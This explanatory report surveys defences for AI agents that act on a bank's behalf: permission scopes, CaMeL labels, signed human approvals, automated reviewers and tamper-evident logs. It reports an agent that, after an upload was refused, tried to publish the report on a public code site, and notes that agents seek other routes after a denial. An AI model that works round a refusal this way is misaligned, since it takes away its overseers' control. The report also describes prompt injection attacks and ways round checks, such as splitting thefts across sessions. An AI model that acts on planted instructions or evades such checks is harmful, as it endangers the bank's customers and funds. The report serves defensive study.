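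When an agent hands work to a helper, the system combines the agent's scope with the scope of the helper's role:

*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

A child agent has only the permissions that its own scope and its parent's scope share, which is the same overlap rule that governs Asor's tokens. The prohibitions in both scopes apply to it. Whatever its parent has already used counts against the child's own ceilings, so handing work over does not reset the budget.

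Muruaga's main claim is that if every outcome the bank wants to prevent requires two particular types of action, and *X* lists such a pair for each outcome, then no sequence of actions that the system admits can produce any of those outcomes. To steal a contract, for example, an agent must read it and send something to an outsider. If *X* contains that pair, the system refuses whichever action comes second because the history already contains the first. An agent might avoid the listed pair by copying the contract into a shared file and sending the file internally, so the system can also prohibit longer sequences in a given order.

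The proof holds only if the list is complete, the system considers actions one at a time, and the list stays the same throughout the session. The first assumption is fragile. In one test, the full list blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but 39.9% succeeded after Muruaga removed one pair. If two helpers act at once, each check may run before the other action enters the history. Someone also has to sort every tool into the right type. In another test, 60 of 200 attacks designed to be inconspicuous got through because the benchmark had classed two tools that export data as tools that only write it.

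A declared purpose can lift the prohibition on a pair of actions if it explicitly authorises both. The purpose of a payments run is to read suppliers' mail and queue payments, so the bank would have to lift the prohibition on that pair. The proof would still cover the theft of contracts, but not a false payment prompted by an email.

Muruaga also tested the system against 24 attack variants, each attempting a forbidden action, and it blocked 23. The exception read data in one session and sent it in another, which the system permits because each session has its own history. An attacker who can reach all ten of the bank's daily sessions could therefore divide a theft between them. Muruaga proposes tracking history across sessions as future work. He designed the attacks himself, and all the tests use synthetic tasks, so nobody yet knows how the system would perform against outsiders in a working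 company.

### Labels on data: CaMeL

Muruaga's system records that the agent read an email and then made a payment, but not whether the account number in the payment came from that email. Information-flow control addresses this by labelling data and restricting where labelled data may go. Computer scientists developed the idea in the 1970s, and CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, applies it to agents.

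CaMeL starts from Willison's Dual LLM pattern, which uses two models. A privileged model plans the work and never sees outside content, and a quarantined model reads outside content and has no tools. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how CaMeL builds on this:

1. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes a program, in a restricted form of Python, that sets out every step.
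2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and stores each tool's result in a variable. The privileged model does not see the contents.
3. When the program needs a fact from an email, the quarantined model extracts it in a fixed form, such as an amount or an address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the inputs and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

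For the payments agent, the program might fetch each message, extract the invoice number and amount, look up the contract, compare the prices, and pay the account in the bank's register. An email requesting payment to another account has no effect, because the program has no step that would act on it. The email's text could still make the quarantined model extract a false amount, and the labels are meant to guard against that. Nikolaou and colleagues give a policy that refuses any payment whose recipient or amount comes from an untrusted source. The bank could follow it by taking the account from its register and the amount from the contract, and using the email only to find out which invoice is due.

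The email would still have some influence, because outside data can decide which of the program's existing branches runs. A supplier that never delivered the goods could therefore trigger a payment that the contract allows.

In its developers' tests, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging work, against 84% for an unprotected agent. *APPA* (2026) describes a related design that opens a separate, confined branch of the agent's work only when the agent needs to read something untrusted. This design completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. The true attack success rate could still be as high as about 0.2%, and the result applies only to the policies the researchers wrote.

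Some results showing zero successful attacks are weaker evidence than they appear. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) compares CaMeL with another labelling system on the 105 attacks in AgentDojo's messaging tasks. The models resisted all 105 under both systems even with the policies switched off, so the test could not measure what the policies added. Current models resist these old, fixed attacks too well for the benchmark to be of much use in evaluating labels.

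Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL by checking the whole program before any of it runs. Their tool translates the program into a diagram of every path it could take and tests each path against rules such as "no payment before the supplier passes verification". If a path breaks a rule, the privileged model gets a description of the failure and rewrites the program. This way, the bank doesn't discover a missing step after the agent has processed half the batch. However, the translation allows for more repetitions of a loop than may occur, so the tool sometimes rejects a safe program.

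### When data passes from one agent to another

CaMeL protects a single agent, but the protection can fail when several protected agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a coordinating agent uses one agent to query a database and another to send notifications, each with its own copy of CaMeL. They asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. A database record contained planted instructions to send the data to an outside email address.

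The database agent and the coordinator both followed their programs. But the coordinator put the summary, including the planted text, into its request to the notification agent. That agent's privileged model treats whatever the coordinator sends as a trusted instruction, so it wrote a program with an extra step that emailed the applicants' details to the outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because the data lost its untrusted label when it passed from one agent to the next.

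Multi-CaMeL is meant to protect the boundary between agents by sending instructions and data through separate channels and passing the labels along with the data. In a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents, with no policies in force, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. On average, multi-CaMeL improves little on separate CaMeLs because few of the benchmark's attacks exploit the boundary, but an attacker who knew about it would target it.

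Multi-CaMeL requires both agents to follow the same protocol, but the bank does not control vendor C's agent. Vendor C would have to keep the bank's labels, pass them to any fourth company, and apply the bank's rules to the answer. Zhou and Zhang treat this as an open problem for the whole field, because a restriction such as "only this recipient may see the document" has to keep its meaning as it passes through each company's tools and agents.

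The bank can still apply its labels to the data it sends and receives. Before a task goes to vendor C, the host checks that vendor C may read each value in it. When the report comes back, the host labels all of it as untrusted, so the bank needs an exception to use any of it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the established way to make one, called "endorsement", which lets a system trust selected outside data for one defined purpose. The bank could endorse vendor C's yes-or-no answer about one supplier and ignore any other text in the report. That would keep out planted instructions but would not protect the bank from a false "yes".

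### What companies use in late 2026

Few companies run anything as elaborate as CaMeL. Surapani and colleagues consider the access control of the large cloud platforms the nearest widely deployed equivalent. On Amazon's Bedrock Agents, Amazon's permission system checks on every call whether the agent may use the function, but not which user's task the call serves or what the agent read beforehand. Limits on combined use are the least developed control. Surapani and colleagues rated ten families of mechanism against seven requirements, and no family scored better than "partial" on limiting combined use.

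In 2026 a Sophos author wrote in a sponsored article in SC Media that no mainstream agent product had adopted CaMeL or the Dual LLM pattern. Sophos sells security products, but the claim is consistent with papers on CaMeL from September and October 2026, which still describe benchmark tests. The article recommends measures companies can deploy now, including sandboxes, which most coding agents offer but often leave switched off. It also recommends sealed tools, in which the credential's holder also writes the request and the agent supplies only the inputs.

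Simple checks have failed in deployed products. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* describes a flaw in the coding agent Cursor, which ran commands automatically if they were on an approved list. Cursor checked commands against the list by name, so an attacker who had tampered with the agent's working environment could make an approved command run hostile code.

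### Who writes the rules

Somebody has to write the rules for each of these checks, and a company with hundreds of agents may not have the staff. The tests took modest work. For AgentDojo's banking tasks, Muruaga sorted 13 tools into 6 types of action and wrote 5 prohibited pairs and 3 longer sequences. He argues that the list grows with the number of outcomes a company wants to prevent, not the number of tools. Banks can also start from rules they already have, since they forbid one employee to both enter and approve a payment.

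Zhou and Zhang describe systems that derive some of the rules automatically from policy documents, the wording of the task, or a user's earlier choices. Automatic rules seem somewhat worse than handwritten ones. Muruaga cites results for Progent, which checks each tool call against written policies. Attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time in AgentDojo and 3.9% in a second benchmark when software generated the policies, and never when people wrote them. Another system, Conseca, derives its policies only from sources that the company has marked as trusted, which keeps outsiders' text from shaping the rules.

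A payments run needs few rules and repeats daily, so a bank can justify writing them by hand. An assistant that handles whatever an employee asks is much harder to cover with rules, and a model will probably generate them.

### Attacks within the rules, and lost work

Some attacks succeed without breaking any rule. In Muruaga's test of 510 attacks that do direct harm, such as making an unwanted purchase, 60.4% still succeeded with all the prohibited pairs in place, because one permitted action was enough. Similarly, in his smaller test on AgentDojo, 14 of the 18 successful attacks used a type of action that the honest task also needed.

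Better rules would catch some of these. A payment system that checks the account against its register and the amount against the contract would refuse many false payments, but it would not catch an invoice for goods that never arrived, which is ordinary fraud.

The checks also block legitimate work, and the loss varies considerably by type of task. In Muruaga's tests, agents completed 60.0% of travel tasks with the checks and 59.8% without them. On banking tasks, completion fell from 68.8% to 50.0% when the system refused every action that needed approval. Labels can also block legitimate work, because a summary of ten documents inherits the restrictions of all ten, and after enough reading an agent may hold nothing it is allowed to send. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the loss from multi-CaMeL tends to shrink as models improve and is modest for the strongest ones, which suggests that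 part of it comes from models planning badly under constraints.

An enforcement point can also hold an action and ask a person to approve it. When Muruaga simulated approvals for the actions that needed them, the completion rate for the banking tasks rose from 50.0% to 58.8%, recovering nearly half of the loss.

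## Human approvals

An approval is a person's explicit permission for a particular action, given before the action takes effect. For example, a payment system might hold a $2,000 payment until a clerk agrees to it. Muruaga's simulated approvals let his agents finish more work, but a simulation cannot show whether a real clerk would notice a false payment among 200 genuine ones.

Companies also use "approval" for less specific consent. When the clerk signs in and agrees that the agent may queue payments, she consents to a class of actions before anyone has proposed a particular one. Zhou and Zhang call this a task grant and reserve "approval" for a confirmation that permits one sensitive operation or expands the grant.

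A person may instead watch the agent work, with the power to stop it. Bank regulators call this human-on-the-loop control, and call approval before the action human-in-the-loop control. Monitoring works only if the person has time to act. An injected agent making one payment a second would reach the bank's daily limit before most people had read the alert, so a bank that relied on monitoring would have to hold the day's payments for some hours. Review afterwards is too late to stop a payment, but it lets people contest what the agent did and perhaps recover the money.

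Some approval prompts also let a user consent to future actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that two coding agents, GitHub's Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex, separate one-off approval from broader permission that lasts for a session or longer. A clerk who chose "don't ask again" for supplier payments would approve one payment and consent to all later ones.

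### What an approval must be tied to

A clerk's approval should cover one operation, one recipient and one amount, and it should expire. Suppose the agent asks a clerk to approve "Pay Northfield Paper $2,000 for invoice 1182". The model wrote that description, so if injected text has taken over the model, it can describe the payment correctly but put a criminal's account number in the tool call. If the clerk approves, the payment system sends the $2,000 to the criminal's account.

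Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) propose in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* that the approval prompt should take the tool, file and recipient from software that records the agent's actual calls. If any of these changes after the person has reviewed them, the system should check again.

An approval can go out of date just as a token can. If the clerk approves a payment at 09:00 and the bank then removes the supplier from its approved list, the payment system should not release the money at noon.

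Even a person who sees the exact action may lack the information to judge it. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor summary totals only. Planted text in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so the user could tell only from the file's history that sending it would break the instruction.

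### SUDP

SUDP, the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol, ties an approval to an exact operation by cryptography. Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, divide the work among an agent that proposes an operation, a person who authorises it, and a custodian that holds the credential and carries the operation out. For a supplier payment, the steps would be:

1. The agent sends the custodian a description in a fixed format. It gives the type of action, the credential to use, the details (the payee's account, the amount and the invoice), who may carry it out, when the permission expires and how many times it may be used.
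2. The custodian adds a random value that it will accept only once, and sends both to the clerk's device.
3. The device displays the description, using software that the agent cannot influence. If the clerk agrees, an authenticator such as a passkey signs a fingerprint of the description and the random value.
4. The custodian recalculates the fingerprint and checks the signature. If anyone has changed the account number, the check fails. A copied approval also fails, because the custodian has already used up its random value.
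5. The custodian makes the payment and returns only the result to the agent.

The authenticator signs β = H(*label* ‖ *r* ‖ H(*o*)), where *o* is the description, *r* is the random value, H is the fingerprint function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data. The label marks the signature as an approval, so nobody can reuse it for another purpose.

The clerk's approval also carries a key that the custodian needs to unlock the stored credential, so a thief who copied the custodian's storage would get nothing usable. But during a payment the custodian has the credential in its working memory, and only special hardware would protect it from someone who had taken over the machine. The protocol itself adds less than a millisecond per call.

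Banks already use a similar method. EU payment rules require the code that authenticates an online payment to be tied to the amount and payee. Yu and colleagues count this among the closest precedents, but the method relies on the customer dealing directly with a trusted app, with no agent in between.

The guarantee depends on how completely the description specifies the action. If it names only "supplier 417" and the payment system looks up the account later, anyone who alters the register in the meantime can redirect the money, so the description has to include the account number. The protocol also allows standing grants with no limit on the number of uses, intended for low-risk work such as reading an inbox. A standing grant to pay suppliers would bring back the broad consent that SUDP is meant to replace.

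Yu and colleagues take the person's decision as given. A clerk who reads the correct account number and does not realise it belongs to a criminal will sign a valid approval for a fraudulent payment.

### How people decide

The largest published test of human approval decisions comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the result. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. In March the company's figure was 93%. A high rate does not prove carelessness, since most requests are routine. If one invoice in 10,000 were false, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of invoices.

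Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them a coding task. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This fall is the usual evidence for approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. But about five in six testers missed the command even early in a session, so fatigue explains only part of the failure. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and a line of code is hard to judge at a glance. A clerk checking a payee and an amount has an easier job and more reason to do it well, though nobody has published a comparable test of payment staff.

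Hossain and colleagues studied how much the display matters. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four displays. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for 960 decisions in all.

| What the prompt displayed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
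| The exact inputs to the tool | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact inputs, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to state the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Giving people more information clearly helped, but they took longer and refused slightly more legitimate requests. The benefit of rearranging the same facts is less certain. After adjustment, the consequence display reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on a link across several earlier steps, both displays led to 7 unsafe approvals out of 30.

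The displays in the study were also always correct. In a separate test, the software that Hossain and colleagues built to detect forbidden consequences found 89.2% of 120 violations. A reviewer who had come to trust the display would probably approve most of the violations it missed.

Current products mostly give people little information for judging a request. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging or exposing users' files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine but authorises whatever the file contains. The reports cover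 only cases where something went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often approvals fail.

People seem to take plans more seriously than single steps. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual requests. Some of the plan rejections will be about taste, since a programmer may dislike a safe plan. Approving a plan also commits the agent to very little, because it can depart from the plan.

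SUDP can combine the two by letting one signature cover an ordered list of exact operations. The clerk could approve a session's 20 payments together, as a list of payees, accounts and amounts. She would make ten decisions a day instead of 200, and the custodian would carry out only the listed payments. She might still skim the list, but it would let her notice things she could miss in separate prompts, such as two payments to the same account.

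### Automated reviewers in place of people

To reduce approval fatigue, Anthropic offers an auto mode in which a classifier (a model that sorts requests) checks each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans since 14 August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps on those plans.

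The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the tester study, or 89%. The testers had approved 800 of those 937. They refused only 6 commands that the classifier would have let through, so having them review the commands it allowed would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. They might have done better if they had seen only a few difficult requests, but the experiment did not test that.

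Anthropic's other evidence is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. A model graded the sessions, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator that Anthropic commissioned, ran 720 injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But the success rate against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode was only 0.09%, so auto mode's reviewer had almost nothing to prevent. The same test is more informative about OpenAI's equivalent, because attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automated review.

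Automated reviewers also miss things. The safety lab Apollo Research attacked auto mode with synthetic examples, and the miss rate was 12% before Anthropic strengthened the classifier and 7% afterwards. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which automated permission systems allowed some actions that went beyond what users had asked for in deliberately ambiguous requests. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

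For a bank, the figures support using an automated reviewer on the routine requests that a tired person would approve anyway, but not using one alone for large payments. A reviewer that misses 7% of attacks misses the same kind each time, and an attacker can keep trying attacks until one gets through.

### Approving 200 invoices a day

If the bank requires an approval for every payment, the 200 daily approvals take three hours and 20 minutes at one minute each. A minute is reasonable because the volunteers who saw the fuller displays took 33 to 39 seconds, and a clerk may also want to open the invoice.

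If one invoice in 10,000 is malicious, the clerk will see one every 50 working days on average, after spending about 167 hours on approvals. If her time costs $40 an hour, the bank pays about $6,700 for each malicious invoice she sees, to prevent a loss of at most $10,000. The bank saves money only if she catches more than two-thirds of the malicious invoices. If she caught 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, each catch would cost about $49,000. She would also notice honest errors such as duplicate invoices, but an ordinary program can find most duplicates.

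The clerk would also refuse some genuine invoices. Volunteers with the best display refused 14.2% of legitimate requests, which would be 28 invoices a day at the bank. But they had reason to be suspicious, because half the requests they saw were unsafe. A clerk who sees a false invoice five times a year will probably refuse fewer genuine ones and miss more false ones.

A threshold that sends only the largest 10% of invoices to a reviewer leaves her 20 a day, so she can spend ten minutes on each in the same 200 minutes. But an attacker can keep payments below the threshold. If it is $5,000 and the bank pays $400,000 of its $500,000 daily limit on an ordinary day, an injected agent could make 20 false payments of $4,900, or $98,000 in total, without anyone's approval.

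Random checks make it riskier for an attacker to keep payments below the threshold. If the clerk also reviewed a random 5% of the smaller payments, the chance that she would see at least one of those 20 would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. This would add only about nine reviews a day. The attacker can't predict which payments will be chosen, but the clerk still has to recognise the false one when she sees it.

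### What regulators call meaningful review

The OCC's framework guides examiners and does not bind banks. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* reports that, under the framework, a reviewer must have the expertise, information, authority and capacity to evaluate, reject, change or halt what the system does. A process that is little more than clicking a button will not necessarily count as meaningful oversight. Greenberg Traurig adds that a high volume of approvals can undermine oversight, as can monitoring that leaves too little time to intervene.

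By that standard, a clerk who approves 200 payments a day from one-line prompts has the authority to refuse them but probably lacks the information and time. A bank could not answer an examiner's concern just by showing that she approved each payment.

The FSB's recommendations are also non-binding. CNA reports that the final version asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and calls more intensive oversight critical in higher-risk uses. The June draft was more specific about payments. It listed human approval or dual authorisation (two people agreeing) above a certain value, and suggested that a person make the payment instead of giving the agent direct access to the payment system.

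Risk-based triggers use reviewers' attention better than requiring approval for everything, and they give an examiner something to test. The Asian Banker notes that the draft favoured high-level human control of an agent's limits over approval of each decision, because reviewing each one does not scale. Triggers also need revision as agents change. The final report, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), warns that an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. For example, a trigger set for an agent that drafts payments would be too loose once the bank let the agent send them.

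The FSB's draft also suggested investigating people who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes. In accounts payable, this would flag a perfect reviewer, because nearly every invoice is genuine. The bank could learn more by copying Anthropic's experiment. It could add one fake invoice a day to the queue, block its payment in advance, and record how often the clerk catches it. Expecting a fake invoice every day should also help her stay alert.

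### Whether approvals mainly shift blame

Security practitioners have become sceptical of approvals. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* uses Anthropic's 93% figure to argue that the person in the loop is not a meaningful safeguard. A harsher complaint is that approvals persist because they let others shift blame when something goes wrong. The log records which clerk approved the payment, so her manager can blame her and the vendor can say that its customer authorised it.

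Vendors can add an approval step with almost no effort, but customers must spend time on it and take on much of the responsibility. A click is also poor evidence that a practitioner has judged the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, rather than growing trust in the agent.

A regulated bank gains only limited protection from blaming the employee who approved an agent's action. Its banking supervisor holds the bank responsible regardless of who approved the action, and may treat a clerk's impossible workload as a failure of the bank's own controls. The approval could also cost the bank an insurance payout, because its insurer could argue, as in the *Apache* case, that an employee had authorised the transfer.

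Banks used approvals before AI to make theft harder. If a second employee must approve a payment, a thief needs an accomplice. This protection depends on the second person having information that the first does not control. A clerk who reads the same planted email as the agent, or the agent's summary of it, has no independent information and will often make the same mistake.

### Where an approval is worth the interruption

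Approvals help most with actions that are rare, hard to reverse and easy to check. A change to a supplier's bank details is all three. Suppose two of the day's 200 invoices list a payment account that is not in the bank's register. The clerk phones each supplier on the number already on file, which takes ten minutes per invoice, or 20 minutes in total.

A criminal who wants to redirect a payment needs an account that he controls, so he can't avoid a review of new accounts by asking for less money. If every malicious invoice names a new account, one in every 100 requests the clerk reviews is malicious, compared with one in 10,000 if she reviews everything. She spends about 17 hours per malicious invoice instead of 167. Calling the supplier on the number in the register gives her information that the attacker did not write. She would still miss a genuine supplier's invoice for goods that never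 arrived, or a thief who had already changed that number.

Approvals help much less when the person can't easily check what they are approving. If the agent hid the terms of a contract in one of its 200 daily requests to vendor C, a clerk would have to read all the requests to find them. A program that allows only a company name and an account number in each request would be a better safeguard. The agent also doesn't need approval to read an invoice or prepare a draft that someone can delete. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission prompts indicate whether the user could undo the action, which would help people save their attention for actions they can't undo.

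A refusal also needs to cover more than one request. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for alternative paths after a person denies permission. In a case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode stopped it. If the clerk refuses a $10,000 payment, an agent might split it into two payments of $5,000, neither of which would need approval if the trigger applies only above $5,000. The payment system should therefore record the refusal against the invoice and the account, and reject every later attempt to pay either until a person lifts the block.

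## Logs that can reconstruct a delegated action

A week after the bank pays invoice 1182, Northfield Paper complains that its $2,000 never arrived. The payment system shows a valid token, an amount under the limit and an account that does not belong to Northfield. The bank has to establish who asked for the payment, which agents acted, under what authority, what content they had read, which rule or person allowed the payment, and what took effect. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) adds the question of whether anyone could have altered the evidence, since all the other answers depend on that.

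### Logs with only one name in them

A log that names only the clerk omits the agent. If it names only a service account, entries from three agents sharing that account look the same, as O'Reilly's article observes. Surapani and colleagues use the term "attribution gap" for calls that carry valid credentials but can't be traced to a task a person authorised. They consider such a call more dangerous than one without credentials because it looks legitimate.

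Recording which agent made the call is only a partial remedy. Nian and colleagues describe a case in which agent A hands a task to agent B, which uses another company's add-on to fetch sensitive data. The log shows B's call, but not that A started the task or that B chose the add-on at runtime.

Logs also need to record failed attempts. Suppose a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. An auditor who sees only the entry for the final email cannot tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or found a way around the rule.

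### One payment, field by field

A fuller record of the Northfield payment might look like this, with invented identifiers:

| Field | Entry | Who holds the original evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trace identifier | 7c1e | The bank's host, which creates it |
| Person who asked | accounts-clerk-12, signed in at 08:55 | The bank's identity provider |
| Instruction | "Pay every invoice in this batch that matches a contract" | Host |
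| Agents | payments-agent, version 2.4, with the model's name and version; vendor C's verification agent | Host; vendor C |
| Authority | Token 5531, for the clerk and payments-agent: queue payments of up to $5,000 until 10:00 | Authorization server |
| Content read | Email 88213, contract 417-B and verification report 3302, with a fingerprint of each | Vendors A, B and C |
| Source of each input | Amount from the contract; account number from the email | Host |
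| Request | Queue $2,000 to the account ending 4471, at 09:14 | Host |
| Earlier attempts | None | Host |
| Rule or approval | Payment rule 12, version 3: allowed, because the amount matched the contract and vendor C's report was favourable; no person approved | Payment system |
| Effect | Payment 90417: $2,000 sent to the account ending 4471 at 09:16 | Payment system |

Because the record gives the source of the account number, the investigator can open email 88213, find the changed bank details, and ask vendor C why its agent confirmed them. The host can record the source reliably if it labels data as CaMeL does. Without labels, it could still search the three documents for the number. The record lists the token's identifier but not the token itself, because a thief could copy the token from the log.

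The IETF (2026) draft by Kasselman and colleagues sets a much shorter minimum, which covers the agent, the person or system it acts for, the tool or resource, the action and the decision on it, the time with a shared identifier, any risk assessment that influenced the decision, and later revocations. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that this minimum leaves out the inputs that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient. A bank could therefore meet it without recording where a payment went. It also omits the content the agent had read.

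Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent complied, however many entries it has. For example, a bank that logs 50,000 payments a year without account numbers can't tell from the log whether any given payment went to a registered account.

### Joining the logs of vendors A, B and C

Vendor A can show when the email arrived and which request fetched it. Vendor B has the contract as it stood that morning. Only vendor C knows which registers its agent consulted and whether a fourth company took part, because A2A hides those steps from the bank. The investigator can match these entries by time and content, but that is slow and uncertain when each vendor handled hundreds of similar requests that day.

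A shared identifier makes the match direct. Model Context Protocol has fixed a place for one in each request's metadata, using W3C Trace Context, a web standard for following a request through several programs. Every step gets its own identifier and carries that of the step that started it. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that a trace can then run from the host through an MCP server to whatever that server calls. For invoice 1182, the joined logs would form a tree:

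- Pay invoice 1182 (bank's host)
  - Fetch email 88213 (vendor A)
  - Fetch contract 417-B (vendor B)
  - Verify supplier 417 (vendor C)
    - Look up the account (fourth company)
  - Queue payment 90417 (bank's payment system)

The tree shows which step started which, even if the vendors' clocks differ. The branch under vendor C exists only if vendor C keeps the identifier and passes it on. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that every A2A server log the identifiers of the workflow, task and calling task, along with the calling agent's verified identity, the scopes and the outcome. The bank would have to require this in vendor C's contract, with a deadline for producing the entries and a minimum time for keeping them.

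OpenTelemetry, an open project that many companies use to trace requests through their software, is developing common names for what agents do. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* include the agent's name and version, the conversation and the model, but software records the instructions and messages only if its operator opts in. A default trace would show that the agent ran, and on which model, but not the text that prompted the payment. Kube Agentic Networking, a project for running agents on the Kubernetes server platform, also sends identifiers for the delegating user and the agent along with the trace, and the user's identifier can be disguised. The OpenTelemetry names may still change. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reported that the project had not officially released them by 21 August.

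A trace identifier helps the investigator find the log entries that belong together, but any program that handles the request can copy or change it. She still has to check that the entries' amounts, accounts and fingerprints agree.

It also doesn't help when the agent's operator is unknown. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) uses the July breach of Hugging Face as its example. Hugging Face saw the harmful actions and stopped them, while OpenAI noticed unusual activity in its own test. Hugging Face had the network traffic and OpenAI had the account records, but a vendor that receives an outside report has no efficient way to find the right session among many.

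### What a sealed log proves

Someone who wants to hide a false payment may try to change the log. A hash chain makes this detectable by linking each entry to the one before. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for checking agents' actions from a separate machine, each row stores a code computed as

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *n* ‖ *record*ₙ)

where H is a fingerprint function, *n* is the row's number and ‖ joins pieces of data. If someone changes the account number in row 500, the code for that row no longer matches. Deleting the row leaves a gap in the numbering.

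An administrator with full control of the log could change row 500 and recompute every later code. Doing so for the rest of the day's 800 tool calls would take a fraction of a second. The bank can make such a change detectable by regularly giving the latest code to an outsider, because the rewritten chain will not match it. A digital signature also proves which key sealed the entries. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the general point that an append-only log run by the same organisation still requires outsiders to trust that organisation.

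Neither method guarantees that an entry is true. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to a coding agent's log and then made the agent's host falsify the log. The host left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and inserted a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

Logs can also be incomplete even when nobody interferes with them. One widely used coding agent accepts only one tool call per turn. When the model sent three at once, the host refused the reply and logged neither the reply nor the refusal. Such refusals left gaps in 19 of 28 runs. If a payments agent's host did the same, the missing reply might be the first one affected by planted text.

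Careful reading is a poor way to detect altered logs. Dai and colleagues changed one detail in each of 115 logs and gave the originals and the altered copies to separate readers. The model they judged best identified 49% of the altered copies and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Panels of three people identified 37% and wrongly flagged 10%. Comparing the host's log, in both directions, with a second log that the test environment kept outside the host worked far better. In a later set of runs, this caught 64 of 66 alterations, and it raised no false alarms on 84 clean logs. These were coding tasks in a controlled environment, but the method needs only an independent record of the same events.

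The bank's payment system and its vendors already write their own logs, which the bank can compare with the host's. Suppose the host's sealed log lists 20 payments for a session and the payment system lists 21. The agent may have made the extra payment by a route the host did not log, or another program may have made it using the same credential. Either way, the bank knows that the sealed log is incomplete.

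Zhao gives a short proof that the second record is necessary. If only the agent and its operators write the log, a period in which every action followed the rules produces the same log as that period with one additional, unlogged violation. No sound method can therefore confirm from the log that every action complied. One genuine violation is enough to disprove that claim.

This gives an auditor three possible verdicts: supported, contradicted and undecidable. In Zhao's constructed example, a firm promises that a person approves every external email with an attachment. For one email, the agent's chat window recorded a click on "confirm", but the authorization server's complete log contained no matching permission, so the promise was false. For another, a storage migration had destroyed the server's log for that hour. Zhao calls that email undecidable and treats the lost log as a separate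 failing. A regulated firm should want the same distinction, because otherwise every gap in its records looks like either a violation or compliance.

### The model's explanation of itself

The host's log may contain a reason for the Northfield payment, such as "the supplier has confirmed its new account". The log proves that the model wrote this, but the model may have made the payment for a different reason. A model writes its explanation the way it writes any other text, so an injection that redirects a payment can also shape the reason given for it.

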